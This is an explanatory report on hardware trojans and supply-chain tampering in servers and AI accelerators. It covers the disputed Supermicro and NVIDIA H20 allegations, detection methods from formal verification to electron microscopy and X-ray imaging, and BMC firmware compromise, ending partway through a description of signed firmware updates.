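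All three companies denied the story. Apple (2018) said that it had never found malicious chips or deliberately planted vulnerabilities in any server, knew of no FBI investigation and was under no gag order. It also corrected details, such as the number of Supermicro servers that one of its subsidiaries had used (about 2,000, not 7,000). Apple guessed that the reporters had confused the story with a 2016 incident, in which it found an infected software driver on a single Supermicro server in a laboratory and concluded that the infection was accidental. Apple's head of information security also told Congress that the company constantly scanned its network for the kind of outgoing traffic such a chip would produce and had found none (iMore, *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?*, 2018). Amazon's cloud division denied ever finding modified hardware or malicious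 chips in Supermicro boards, or taking part in a government investigation (AWS, *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article*).

The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had "no reason to doubt" the companies' statements, according to CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*. Neither agency claimed to have examined any boards, which limits the weight of their support.

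In a letter to customers, Supermicro (2018) said that an outside firm had tested a representative sample of its boards and found no malicious hardware. The sample included the type of board shown in the article and boards bought by companies named in it. Menn (2018) identifies the firm as Nardello in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*, citing a person familiar with the work. Supermicro commissioned the review, and its letter doesn't give the number of boards tested. If spies had altered only a few boards meant for particular customers, the sample could easily have missed them.

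In February 2021, Bloomberg reported that its first article "only captured part of a larger chain of events". The new article described secret US counterintelligence investigations of Supermicro going back years, but did not expand on the claims about Apple and Amazon. Supermicro (2021) called the article "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations" and maintained that the US government had never contacted the company about such investigations. The NSA, which had been "befuddled" by the first article, told Bloomberg that it could not confirm the new claims.

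Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, found that Bloomberg's second article relied heavily on anonymous or second-hand sources. A named source had already disavowed the first article, published in 2018, but Bloomberg had not retracted it. Hackett also asked why no spy chip had surfaced in public in more than two years, and none appears to have surfaced since.

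No one has publicly produced the chip, which weakens the story more than it would weaken a claim about a trojan inside a processor. An inspector can see an extra component on a circuit board, at least under magnification or X-ray, and can compare the board with another of the same model. The 2018 article claimed that several companies had received altered boards, so a number of people should have been able to produce one. The companies had commercial reasons to deny the story, but detailed false denials would have exposed them to investor lawsuits. The claim about Apple and Amazon is therefore probably wrong, at least as Bloomberg told it. The vaguer 2021 claim, that US agencies secretly investigated Supermicro, is harder to assess because an investigation could have taken place without finding any tampering.

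### Alleged without physical evidence: NVIDIA's H20

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an accelerator NVIDIA sold in China. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips or turn them off remotely. TRT World (2025) reports that the regulator gave two grounds: US lawmakers had called for tracking and location features in exported chips, and US AI experts had supposedly revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling chips was already mature.

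Neither ground is evidence about the H20 itself. The lawmakers' proposal suggests, if anything, that they thought exported chips lacked such features, and NVIDIA could have the technology without having put it in the H20. (The section on export controls covers the debate over requiring such features.) The regulator also said that "serious security issues" had come to light, but it provided no measurement, circuit image or firmware file to support the claim.

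NVIDIA denied the allegation the same day. Gülen (2025) reports in *Nvidia denies H20 AI chip “back doors” for China* that the company's chief security officer, David Reber, later wrote that its chips had "no back doors", kill switches or spyware. Outsiders cannot verify either NVIDIA's denial or the regulator's suspicion without access to the design.

Experts cited in TMTPost's *Nvidia Denies Backdoors in H20 AI Chips* called the summons early supervision, not a formal investigation, and Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. China later required a security review of NVIDIA processors and urged its AI companies to buy domestic chips in the meantime, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. No technical finding from the regulator or the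 review appears to have become public. Without a technical examination, neither the allegation nor the denial should count for much, because the government wanted companies to buy Chinese chips and NVIDIA wanted to keep selling in China.

### Are trojans rare, or rarely found?

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a hardware trojan in any commercial chip, including AI accelerators. Sisejkovic and colleagues knew of none outside research in 2023, and the later allegations about inverters and the H20 haven't led to a confirmed case. The Microsemi feature comes closest, but Microsemi maintains that the designer put it there for testing, in which case it isn't a trojan.

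One explanation is that trojans really are rare. Attackers have easier options, such as exploiting an accidental flaw, altering firmware or intercepting a delivery. Inserting a trojan at a foundry requires access and expertise, and the attacker must plan it long before knowing who will buy each chip. The trojan also remains in the silicon as permanent evidence, and a foundry caught inserting one could lose most of its customers. Researchers have a strong incentive to look for trojans, since the first to prove such a case would become famous.

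The other explanation is that trojans exist but remain secret. Searching a chip thoroughly destroys it and requires rare skills, so few owners try. If someone notices a trojan, it may look like a design error or, as with Microsemi, a test feature. A company that finds one may keep quiet, and an intelligence agency might prefer to watch a foreign trojan without alerting whoever planted it. The NSA was intercepting equipment by 2010, but the public found out only through a leak four years later.

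How much the silence proves depends on how likely a trojan is to become public. Suppose that chance is *d* for each separate trojan operation, and that there have been *N* of them. If the operations come to light independently, the chance that all of them are still secret is

(1 − *d*)^*N*.

If 50 operations each had a 10% chance of exposure, the chance that all of them stayed secret would be about 0.5%. If each had a 1% chance of exposure, it would be about 61%. Nobody knows the real chance of exposure, *d*, but it is surely higher for a trojan in every copy of a popular chip, which many laboratories may examine, than for one in a few chips sent to a single target. The public record is therefore fairly good evidence against trojans in widely sold chips, but poor evidence against targeted ones.

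The lack of confirmed cases is even weaker evidence against tampering in accelerators, because they are expensive, their circuits are enormous, and most are in data centres whose owners have little reason to cut them up. A government worried about accelerators from a rival country would be wrong to take much comfort from it, and just as wrong to treat an accusation like the one against the H20 as a confirmed case.

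## Looking for trojans in chip designs and in chip behaviour

Engineers can look for a trojan without cutting up the chip, either by examining the design before it goes to the foundry or by running the finished chip and measuring how it behaves. Examining the design covers every copy made from it, provided the foundry makes no changes. A buyer who has never seen the design can still test a finished chip, but the result applies only to that chip.

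Researchers have demonstrated in the laboratory trojans that target neural-network accelerators, according to the engineering association IEEE. But most published results on detecting trojans come from much smaller circuits.

### Checking a design against rules

In a formal check, an engineer states a rule that the chip must always obey, such as that one customer's program can never read another customer's memory. Software translates the design and the rule into mathematics and searches for a series of inputs that breaks the rule. The software either finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time or memory. Because it analyses all possible inputs together, it can find a trigger that ordinary testing would almost never hit.

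With large chips, the software often runs out of time or memory. A circuit with *n* bits of storage can be in as many as 2^*n* states, so 100 bits allow about 10^30, and an accelerator stores hundreds of millions of bits on the chip. *TrojanWhisper* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024) lists this "state-space explosion" as the main weakness of formal checks. Companies get around it by simplifying the design or checking one block at a time, but then they may miss a problem that arises only when blocks work together.

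Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026), in *ADVERSARIAL*, point out that a formal check can replace a golden reference only if the specification covers everything the circuit is allowed to do, which is realistic only for some kinds of design. If the specification is incomplete, a chip can satisfy every rule the engineers wrote and still contain a trojan that does something they didn't think to rule out.

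Information-flow tracking makes the rules more general. An engineer labels some data as secret, such as an encryption key. Software follows the label through every gate whose output depends on that data and raises an alarm if the label reaches somewhere it shouldn't, such as a network port. The engineer doesn't have to guess what the trojan looks like or what triggers it. But encrypted messages also depend on the key and are supposed to leave the chip, so the engineer has to allow exceptions, and each exception weakens the check.

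AI can take over some of this work. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan et al., 2026) tested an automated language-model workflow on NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator design. The workflow listed what needed protecting in the module that receives configuration requests, proposed a threat and wrote the tests. In simulation, the module forwarded 30 of 31 requests without checking whether the sender had permission. The other request went to an unused address.

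This isn't a trojan, and Hasan and colleagues stress that it is a weakness only if an untrusted part of the larger chip can reach the module. They tested only one module, with particular inputs, and proved nothing about the rest. Outsiders can't run even this limited test on NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, because they don't have the design.

### Learning what a trojan looks like

Machine learning avoids the need to write rules by hand. A netlist is a graph in which the nodes are gates and the links are wires. A graph neural network starts with a few numbers describing each gate, then repeatedly updates them using the numbers of neighbouring gates, until they also reflect the gate's surroundings. The network learns from labelled examples to use these numbers to classify a gate or a whole design as clean or suspicious.

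*TROJAN-GUARD* (Thorat, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) trained several such networks on graphs made from the source text of 51 designs, 40 with trojans and 11 without. The designs came from Trust-Hub, a public collection, and from an open-source processor. The best network had a precision of 98.66% (nearly all the designs it flagged contained trojans) and a recall of 92.30% (it found about twelve of every thirteen trojaned designs).

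Those figures are less impressive than they look, because each round of testing used about nine trojaned designs and two clean ones. A program that flagged every design would have had a precision of about 82% and a recall of 100%. Thorat and colleagues averaged five rounds with different splits of the data, but 11 clean designs are still far too few to measure how often the network raises a false alarm.

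The method that Popryho and colleagues presented in July 2026 needs no labelled examples. It rewrites a netlist using only one kind of gate, learns which connections are typical of that design, and ranks the gates from most to least unusual. An analyst then inspects the top of the list. This should work because ordinary circuits repeat the same patterns, whereas a trojan's trigger tends to have unusual connections.

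They tested it on small Trust-Hub circuits and on larger designs with up to 9.87 million nodes. The average AUC was 0.84, although the paper's conclusion gives 0.81. AUC is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen trojan gate above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

In the largest design, which had 9.87 million nodes, the top 10% of the list contained about 90% of the trojan nodes. That 10% was still nearly a million nodes, and only about 154 of them, or one in 6,400, belonged to trojans. An analyst might need to recognise only a few of those 154 to uncover a trojan, but would still have to search through many other nodes to find them. Some of the small circuits gave worse results. In one, the top 10% contained 10% of the trojan nodes, which is no better than picking nodes at random.

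Real chips also contain test circuits, which can look as unusual as a trojan. Popryho and colleagues suggest removing them before the analysis, but the Trust-Hub circuits they used had none, so it's unclear how well this would work. Removing them would also be a mistake if the test circuit itself were the worry, as in the Microsemi case.

It is also unclear how well the method would work on modern chips that combine many functions, which have hundreds of millions to tens of billions of gates. Its running time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the design, so analysing a chip that large may be feasible, but the list of suspects would also grow.

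Language models can read a design's source text. TechRadar's *AI can detect malicious chip vulnerabilities with a 97% success rate* describes PEARL, a University of Missouri system that asks a general-purpose model whether a piece of chip code contains a trojan, sometimes after showing it a few solved examples. The researchers used designs from Trust-Hub and from ISCAS 85 and 89, two older sets of test circuits. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached up to 97% accuracy, and DeepSeek-V2 about 91%. Both models are now badly out of date, and current ones may well do better. Accuracy combines missed trojans and false alarms, so the 97% figure doesn't show how common either was.

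The models may have been trained on the test material, since Trust-Hub's designs have been public for more than a decade. When Faruque and colleagues altered the code in their own test designs, Gemini 1.5 Pro still detected every trojan, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 did worse, and all three models became less accurate at locating the trojans. The models may have relied partly on familiar code, though the altered code may also just have been harder to read.

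### How far the benchmarks can be trusted

All these detectors were trained or tested at least partly on Trust-Hub designs. In *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits*, Shakya, He and colleagues (2017) explain that they developed a set of circuits with trojans because researchers had no standard way to compare detection methods. In *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, Krieg (2023) counts 106 designs in the Trust-Hub collection, including encryption circuits, small microcontrollers and communication controllers.

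Krieg studied 83 of them and judged only three to be effective trojans. In many of the others, the malicious part worked in a simulation of the source text but disappeared or malfunctioned once design software turned the text into a circuit. Some triggers apparently could never fire. In one large group, the encryption circuits all came with extra files, modules or connections that an engineer would probably notice.

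Krieg's criteria are strict. A design has to pass all four, and a stray file can be enough to fail it, even though a program that analyses gates would never read that file. Trojans that don't work are a more serious problem and could bias results in either direction. Extra connections make a trojan easier to find in the design, but running the circuit can't reveal a trigger that never fires. The small circuits in the July 2026 study are a special case because they belong to an automatically generated group that Krieg left out.

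A 2025 contest organised by Cadence, a chip-design software company, gives better evidence about false alarms. Entrants knew which ten types of trojan to expect and had to find them in 60 new netlists, 20 of which were clean. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) reports that the top five teams classified only 70% of the clean netlists correctly, which means they raised false alarms on about six of the 20.

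Nader Tehrani and colleagues did much better with rules they wrote by hand for the ten types. The rules wrongly flagged only one clean netlist and identified the trojans' gates almost perfectly, whereas a neural network the researchers trained for comparison did poorly. But the rules work because the trojans are known, so there is no particular reason to expect the rules to flag an eleventh type. Nobody has tried them on industrial designs produced with other software and other standard cells.

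New types of trojan do seem to appear. North Dakota State University (NDSU, 2026) announced in May that its researchers and colleagues in Illinois had discovered a class of trojan that evades "every existing security check", along with a way to detect it. "Every" is a bold claim for a press release, but the general worry is reasonable because someone planting a trojan could first test it against the published detectors. Krieg also notes that, without a confirmed case, researchers have no real examples on which to check their methods.

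### How many alarms would be real

Suppose a detector did work just as well on real designs. If trojans are rare, most of its alarms will still be false. Say it catches 97% of trojaned designs, wrongly flags 3% of clean ones, and one design in 10,000 contains a trojan. Among a million designs, 100 have trojans, and the detector catches 97 of them. It also flags 3% of the 999,900 clean designs, or 29,997. The share of alarms that are real is

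97 / (97 + 29,997) ≈ 0.32%,

or about one in 310.

Catching more trojans would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. If the detector caught all 100, one alarm in 301 would be real. Reducing false alarms helps far more. At a false-alarm rate of 0.03%, about one alarm in four would be real, compared with about one in 3,100 at the leading contest teams' rate of 30%.

A second detector could help separate real alarms from false ones, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the Cadence contest, every team wrongly flagged the same clean netlist as trojaned, and so did the hand-written rules.

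A false alarm about a whole design may be tolerable, because a company designs few chips and can investigate each one. Alarms about individual gates are much harder to follow up, since a 3% false alarm rate across ten million gates would produce 300,000 false alarms. In this example, passing the check lowers the chance that a design contains a trojan from one in 10,000 to about one in 323,000. These figures assume that the 97% holds for trojans nobody has seen before, and there is little evidence that it does.

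### Why ordinary tests miss rare triggers

Manufacturers test finished chips by feeding them inputs and comparing the outputs with the correct ones. These functional tests are fast and good at finding manufacturing faults, but a chip with an untriggered trojan passes them.

If a trojan's trigger is one exact value of *k* independent bits, a random input has a 1/2^*k* chance of matching it, so random testing takes about 2^*k* tries on average. At a billion tries a second, that is about 4 seconds for *k* = 32 and about 585 years for *k* = 64. Testing a thousand identical chips at once would cut the 585 years to about seven months, but adding ten bits to the trigger would roughly cancel that gain. A trigger that requires several values in the right order can take even longer to find. Even if a test activates the trojan, the tester may not notice if it leaks data without changing the result.

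Searching with random inputs is inefficient. *COVERT* (2026) presents a method for off-the-shelf processors in which language models write test programs that cause rare events inside the chip, which an attacker might use as triggers. The method needs no golden reference, which makes it more practical for a buyer, but it covers only the kinds of event that the test programs are designed to cause. Popryho and colleagues note that other efforts to activate rare triggers have required a lot of computation on large designs.

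### Fingerprinting a chip by its power use

Even a waiting trojan may draw a little power or slow down nearby signals. Side-channel fingerprinting looks for such traces from outside the chip. With power measurements, it works like this:

1. The inspector chooses a fixed task, such as encrypting a block of data, and runs it many times on chips that are known to be clean.
2. An instrument measures the power thousands of times during each run. The resulting curve is called a trace.
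3. Software builds a statistical description of the clean traces, including how much they differ from one another.
4. The inspector sets a threshold for how unusual a trace may be. If 1% of clean traces exceed it, the false-alarm rate is 1%.
5. The inspector runs the same task on a suspect chip. If its trace exceeds the threshold, the chip goes on to slower and more conclusive checks, such as opening it and imaging the circuit.

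The main difficulty is again that no two clean chips are exactly alike, and age and temperature add to the differences. Repeating a measurement averages out random noise in the instrument, but it doesn't remove a real difference between two chips.

For example, suppose the power use of clean chips follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%, and a trojan adds 0.1%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the inspector would flag only about 1.05% of the trojaned chips, compared with 1% of the clean ones. The trojan would have to add about 15% to be caught three times out of four. Methods that use the shape of the whole trace, or compare different parts of the same chip, can do better, but a small enough trojan will still be undetectable against the normal variation between chips.

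In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (January 2026), Thummala, Winton and colleagues tried power fingerprinting on an Atmel XMEGA128D4, a small microcontroller. They recorded 2,000 power traces while it encrypted data with normal firmware, and 2,000 more with firmware that contained four malicious changes. They used 1,600 of the clean traces to train two neural networks, one to produce fake traces and one to tell them from real ones. They used the second network as the detector and set its threshold with the other 400 clean traces.

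The detector flagged 93.2% of the tampered traces at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 97.1% at a rate of 5%. Thummala and colleagues also tested each change separately, with 1,000 traces for each.

| Change to the firmware | Flagged at 1% false alarms | Flagged at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Extra activity after a particular input | 100% | 100% |
| An added delay | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| A small error in the encrypted output | 52.6% | 70.1% |
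| A hidden command | 0% | 0% |

The detector missed the hidden command because nobody used the command during the test. A fingerprint covers only what the chip does while the inspector is measuring it. The result of exactly 0% is still odd, since a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate should have flagged about ten of those 1,000 traces by chance. Something other than the firmware may have changed between the recordings.

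A bigger limitation, which Thummala and colleagues acknowledge, is that every trace came from one microcontroller in one session. The 1% is therefore the share of measurements from a single clean chip that looked suspicious, and the experiment did not measure how many clean chips would. It also did not include manufacturing variation, the main obstacle to this kind of check. The researchers altered the firmware, not the circuits, so the results are better evidence that power measurements can reveal compromised firmware than hardware trojans.

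The method is fast, though. Recording 2,000 traces took minutes, whereas Thummala and colleagues estimate that X-ray scanning and dismantling take days to weeks per device. They propose using it to screen for parts that need the slower examination, which seems sensible for cheap microcontrollers that a company buys by the thousand.

Trojans are much harder to detect in an accelerator than in the microcontroller, which works through one short task at a time. An accelerator performs thousands of operations at once and adjusts its clock speed to heat and load. A trojan of 10,000 transistors would be about one 20-millionth of a Blackwell GPU. If its power use were in proportion, that power would be far smaller than the normal differences in power use between chips.

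The detector is also specific to one type of chip doing one task, and it may need retraining after a change of firmware, clock or voltage. A data centre would have to repeat the measurements after many of its updates, using golden chips that it probably doesn't have.

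## Comparing finished chips with their designs under the microscope

An inspector who has a chip's design file doesn't need a golden chip. The inspector can open the chip, photograph its circuits with an electron microscope and check them against the file, cell by cell. This can expose a trojan whose trigger never fires and whose power use is too small to measure. It can't expose a trojan that was already in the file, and it destroys the chip. (The section on trusted factories covers who holds design files.)

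### How the comparison works

In 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, carried out the whole process on four chips and published the images, reduced design files and software. It has five steps:

1. **Open and thin the chip.** The standard cells are in the lowest layer, beneath all the wiring, so the inspector approaches them from the back. Milling and then chemical etching remove the silicon that covers them.
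2. **Photograph it.** A scanning electron microscope takes several thousand images, and software stitches them together. Vias, the tiny metal plugs that connect the cells to the wiring, appear as bright spots.
3. **Align the picture with the design file.** The file gives the type and position of every cell. A picture taken from the back is a mirror image, and stitching errors distort it slightly. Software corrects for both and cuts out each cell.
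4. **Compare each cell.** Gaps between working cells contain filler cells, which perform no logic and should have no vias, so a via there suggests that someone has added a cell. The software compares each working cell with another on the same chip that has the same label in the design file. If they look different, someone may have swapped one of them.
5. **Review the flagged cells by hand.** Many turn out to be dust or a blurred image.

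The reference pictures come from the chip itself, so the inspector needs the design file mainly to find out which cell should be where. The comparison covers only the lowest layer, so it would miss a change confined to the wiring above. To check the wiring, an inspector has to remove and photograph the metal layers one at a time.

### What the 2023 study found

Moos had designed the four chips during doctoral research and had them manufactured, so the team had both the chips and their designs. Nobody could add a trojan to a finished chip, so Moos altered the design files. Moos made ten changes at random positions in each file, so that the chip appeared to have four added cells and six swapped ones. The colleagues searching for the changes didn't know the positions.

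The chips came from four generations of manufacturing process, each named by a length in nanometres (nm). Processes with smaller numbers are newer and pack the cells more tightly.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, including filler | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
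| Swapped cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Time to take the images | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Computing time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were swapped cells on the 28 nm chip. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports about 500 false alarms in more than 1.5 million cells, or one in 3,000. The table's figures add up to 517 in 3.4 million, or one in 6,600, probably because the table includes filler cells. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms, so working in a clean room could prevent nearly a third of them. It could also prevent misses, since one speck or hair can cover a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip.

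Altering the files instead of the chips was a reasonable shortcut, because a mismatch looks the same whichever side has changed. Moos's random choice of changes matters more. A working trojan usually needs several cells, so the inspector has several chances to notice it, but its builder can choose cells that are hard to tell apart. The samples were also small. Finding all 30 changes on the three older chips is still compatible with a true miss rate of almost 10%, and six swaps are far too few to estimate the rate at 28 nm.

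### Cells that look alike

The three misses could have been due to poor images or to the cells themselves. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* tested which by reanalysing the same images in March 2026. The researchers represented each type of cell by the positions of its vias, combining up to 50 copies to remove noise. They compared every pair of types with the same width but different functions, since a cell of another width wouldn't fit in the same space. They scored each pair from 0, where no vias matched, to 1, where all of them did.

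The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older chips and 0.5 on the 28 nm chip. Five pairs of cell types at 28 nm scored a perfect 1, as did one pair at 90 nm and one at 40 nm. The closest pairs on the 65 nm chip scored 0.97. In nearly all these pairs, one cell outputs the opposite of the other, so swapping them can change what a circuit does without changing how it looks.

Sharper images of the same kind wouldn't distinguish cells whose vias are in identical places. Some electron-microscope methods might distinguish some of these pairs because they also show dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. The researchers expect these methods to be costly and difficult to use on a whole chip. They also predict that even smaller processes will have more look-alike cells, although they had data from only one 28 nm cell library.

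Their matching method flags a cell if another type fits the picture clearly better than the type named in the design file. On the original test it found all 24 swapped cells, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed. False alarms about swapped cells fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nm and from 343 to 91 at 28 nm. But they rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm, and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nm, where the software mistook bright specks for vias. The paper's text describes a reduction on three of the four chips, but its results show one on only two. The older method handled the 65 nm images much better, so the researchers suggest using both.

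The method found all 24 swaps, but when the researchers simulated swaps between the most similar cells, it could not reliably tell the perfect matches apart. They also considered only attackers who exchange one standard cell for another. A foundry could in principle change a circuit's behaviour by altering its dopants, leaving every via in place. A clean result at 28 nm is therefore good evidence against careless or random changes, but much weaker evidence against changes by a skilled attacker who knows how inspectors work.

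Designers can make such swaps visible, with little overhead, by leaving the look-alike cells out of sensitive designs. An attacker could still insert one, but it would not resemble any cell that belongs there. For the 28 nm process, the defence required excluding nine types of cell. In a small processor core, the exclusion increased the area by 0.013% and power use by 0.022%, and slowed the circuit by 0.047%.

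The overhead for an accelerator on a newer process is unknown, and it could be higher if the designer has to exclude more cells. Only the designer can apply this defence, and only before manufacture. The researchers also want foundries to stop offering cells with identical via patterns, so that each designer doesn't have to exclude them.

### X-rays and infrared light

An inspector could in principle check a chip's circuits with X-rays and still use the chip afterwards. The sharpest X-ray method is ptychography. A beam illuminates a series of small, overlapping spots, and a detector records the pattern of X-rays scattered from each one. A computer then works out what structure would produce those patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image. The method doesn't need the lenses that limit ordinary X-ray microscopes.

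*High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) reports a resolution of 4 nm on a commercial chip made with a 7 nm process, which was enough to study individual transistors. But the sample was less than 5 micrometres wide, and according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, the team cut it out of the chip with an ion beam. Cutting out the sample destroyed the chip, although the scan itself left the sample intact.

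Speed is an even bigger obstacle. The method captured 14,000 resolution elements a second. If each is a cube 4 nm wide, that is about 77 cubic micrometres a day, and scanning one square millimetre of chip to a depth of 4 micrometres would take about 140 years. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues acknowledge in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that such methods are too slow for large-scale inspection, and propose using the regular structure of chips to speed them up.

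A technique called laminography tilts the chip in the beam, so no sample has to be cut out. In a 2019 demonstration described in the journal Engineering, researchers polished a chip made with a 16 nm process down to a thickness of 20 micrometres before scanning it. An overview scan took 30 hours, and a detailed scan with a resolution of 18.9 nm took another 60 hours to cover an area 40 micrometres square. At that rate, a detailed scan of one square millimetre would take more than four years.

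The US Department of Energy's *One Day's Work in an Hour* (2026) describes a newer microscope that produces a three-dimensional image in about an hour, compared with a day on earlier equipment. The microscope resolved details smaller than 20 nm in a microelectronics sample. *Fast Ptychographic Near-Field Computed Tomography* (2026) also reports scans that took nearly an hour and could be shortened to about 30 minutes. Each scan covers one small field of view, and a whole chip would need a great many scans.

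*Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* (Nikitin, Mittone and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives up some resolution for speed. A microscope with an X-ray lens scanned an area 20 micrometres square in about a minute, at a resolution of 50 nm. At that rate, one square millimetre would take about 42 hours, which is close to the speed of the electron microscope in the 2023 study. This excludes the time needed to position the sample, which currently takes longer than the scan. A resolution of 50 nm is also too coarse to check the cells of a modern accelerator. Radiation or heat damaged some samples during alignment.

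These methods need a synchrotron, a large research machine that produces very intense X-rays, and there are only a few dozen in the world. According to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), commercial laboratory X-ray tools typically resolve details of 300 nm to 1 micrometre, and the industry has no good way to make quick, non-destructive images in-house at resolutions finer than 500 nm. Even at a synchrotron, preparing a chip for a non-destructive scan often damages it. In an experiment described in *BeST* (2026), researchers exposed the die of a 40 nm microcontroller, thinned it from the back and scanned one region.

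Infrared imaging is much simpler. Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so an inspector can look through the back of a chip at the circuits on the other side. Accelerators are usually mounted face down, so removing the cooler and any lid exposes the back. The engineer Andrew Huang developed a technique for looking inside packaged chips, but according to *Researchers Spot Silicon-Level Hardware Trojans in Chips, Release Their Algorithm*, it lacks the resolution to check individual cells.

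The infrared light has a wavelength of about a micrometre, so an ordinary microscope can't use it to separate points much less than half a micrometre apart. The average cell on the 28 nm chip is only about 0.8 micrometres across. Infrared can still reveal the wrong die or a large extra block of circuitry, and it is cheap enough to use on many chips. Some researchers have proposed building optical markers into the cells so that an infrared microscope could tell them apart, but the designer would have to include the markers from the start.

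### Scaling up to an accelerator

Nobody appears to have published a full comparison of this kind for a modern AI accelerator, but the 2023 results allow a rough estimate. A die of 800 square millimetres is close to the largest that current machines can print in one piece. If it had a billion standard cells, a rate of one false alarm per 3,000 cells would produce about 333,000 false alarms.

If a person needs 30 seconds to judge each flag, the review would take about 2,800 hours, or seven weeks for a team of ten. That is tedious but affordable for a government or a large company. But a billion cells is probably too low an estimate. At the density of the 28 nm chip, a die of this size would hold about 1.2 billion cells, including filler, and newer processes pack them much more tightly. Ten billion cells would produce 3.3 million flags, and the same team would need more than a year to review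 them.

The false-alarm rate could also be quite different. The 2026 method raised 91 false alarms at 28 nm, or about one in 16,000 cells of all kinds (62,000 per billion). At 65 nm it raised more than one in 115, or almost nine million per billion. Image quality therefore affects the workload far more than the exact number of cells does.

Taking the images would be slower than reviewing the flags. In their 2023 study, Puschner and colleagues needed 36 hours to image 0.96 square millimetres of a 28 nm chip. At that speed, one microscope would take about 3.4 years to image an 800-square-millimetre die. Smaller features need finer images, and halving the pixel width quadruples the number of pixels. With 1 nm pixels at two microseconds each, the die would take about 51 years. Several microscopes could share the work, but the laboratory would first have to expose the cells evenly over an area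 hundreds of times larger than in the 2023 study.

A standard-cell comparison also leaves out much of an accelerator. On-chip memory has its own layout and would need a separate check. Some of the newest manufacturing processes put power lines on the back of the chip, where they would block the view from that side. The package also contains stacks of high-bandwidth memory, each made of many thin dies bonded on top of one another. An inspector would have to separate and prepare each die, and would need the memory maker's design files for the comparison. Blackwell has two GPU dies, which doubles the work on the processor alone.

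This inspection directly examines only one accelerator. The result is some evidence about the others, because a change to one of the foundry's masks appears in every chip printed with it. But a buyer can't tell from the outside which masks produced a particular chip. Random sampling helps, as it does with counterfeits, but each check destroys an accelerator and may take years of microscope time.

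Before destroying a chip to image it, an inspector can measure its power use and signal delays. If the images show no tampering, those measurements can serve as the golden reference that side-channel tests usually lack. Normal variation between chips could still hide a small trojan in one of the other accelerators.

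## Compromised firmware in servers and network equipment

An attacker can gain much the same control over an AI server by altering its firmware as by altering its circuits, without needing access to a foundry. Firmware can also be altered on equipment that is already installed, sometimes over the internet. Investigators have found altered firmware on working servers and firewalls, but nobody has publicly confirmed a trojan in a commercial chip.

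### A computer inside the server

The BMC is an attractive target because an intruder who controls it can do whatever staff normally use it for. That includes switching the server on and off, viewing its screen remotely, installing an operating system and updating other firmware. The BMC also has its own processor, memory, network connection and storage chip. Eclypsium, a US company that sells firmware security, argues that a backdoor in the BMC of NVIDIA's DGX servers could control all the software on the machine, including AI models, their training data and their results. Eclypsium has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but most of its claim follows from what the BMC normally does.

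Malicious BMC code survives the usual remedy for an infected computer, reinstalling the operating system, because the BMC's firmware is on a separate chip on the board, not on the server's drives. Replacing every drive would not remove it either. The code could then interfere with the new operating system, particularly if staff install that system through the BMC.

Compromised firmware matters most when customers take turns on the same machine. In a 2019 experiment called Cloudborne, Eclypsium rented a whole server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the BMC firmware, added a BMC user account and returned the server. When the researchers rented the same machine again, IBM had deleted the account, but the firmware change was still there. IBM responded by rewriting the BMC firmware on every such server before passing it to the next customer.

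Rewriting the firmware is the right remedy, but a baseboard management controller (BMC) normally installs its own updates, so malicious firmware can report that it installed the clean version without doing so. To be sure of removing the malicious code, a technician has to write to the storage chip directly or replace the board.

### How signed updates and secure boot work

Manufacturers use two related checks to keep unauthorised firmware off a BMC. The first four steps below protect updates, and the last two make up secure boot.

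1. The manufacturer runs the finished firmware through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of digits called a hash. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash.
2. The manufacturer signs the hash with a private key, which it keeps secret, and puts the signature in the update file.
3. An administrator uploads the file. The BMC calculates the hash again and uses the manufacturer's public key to check that the signature matches it.
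4. If they match, the BMC writes the new firmware to its storage chip. If not, it rejects the file.
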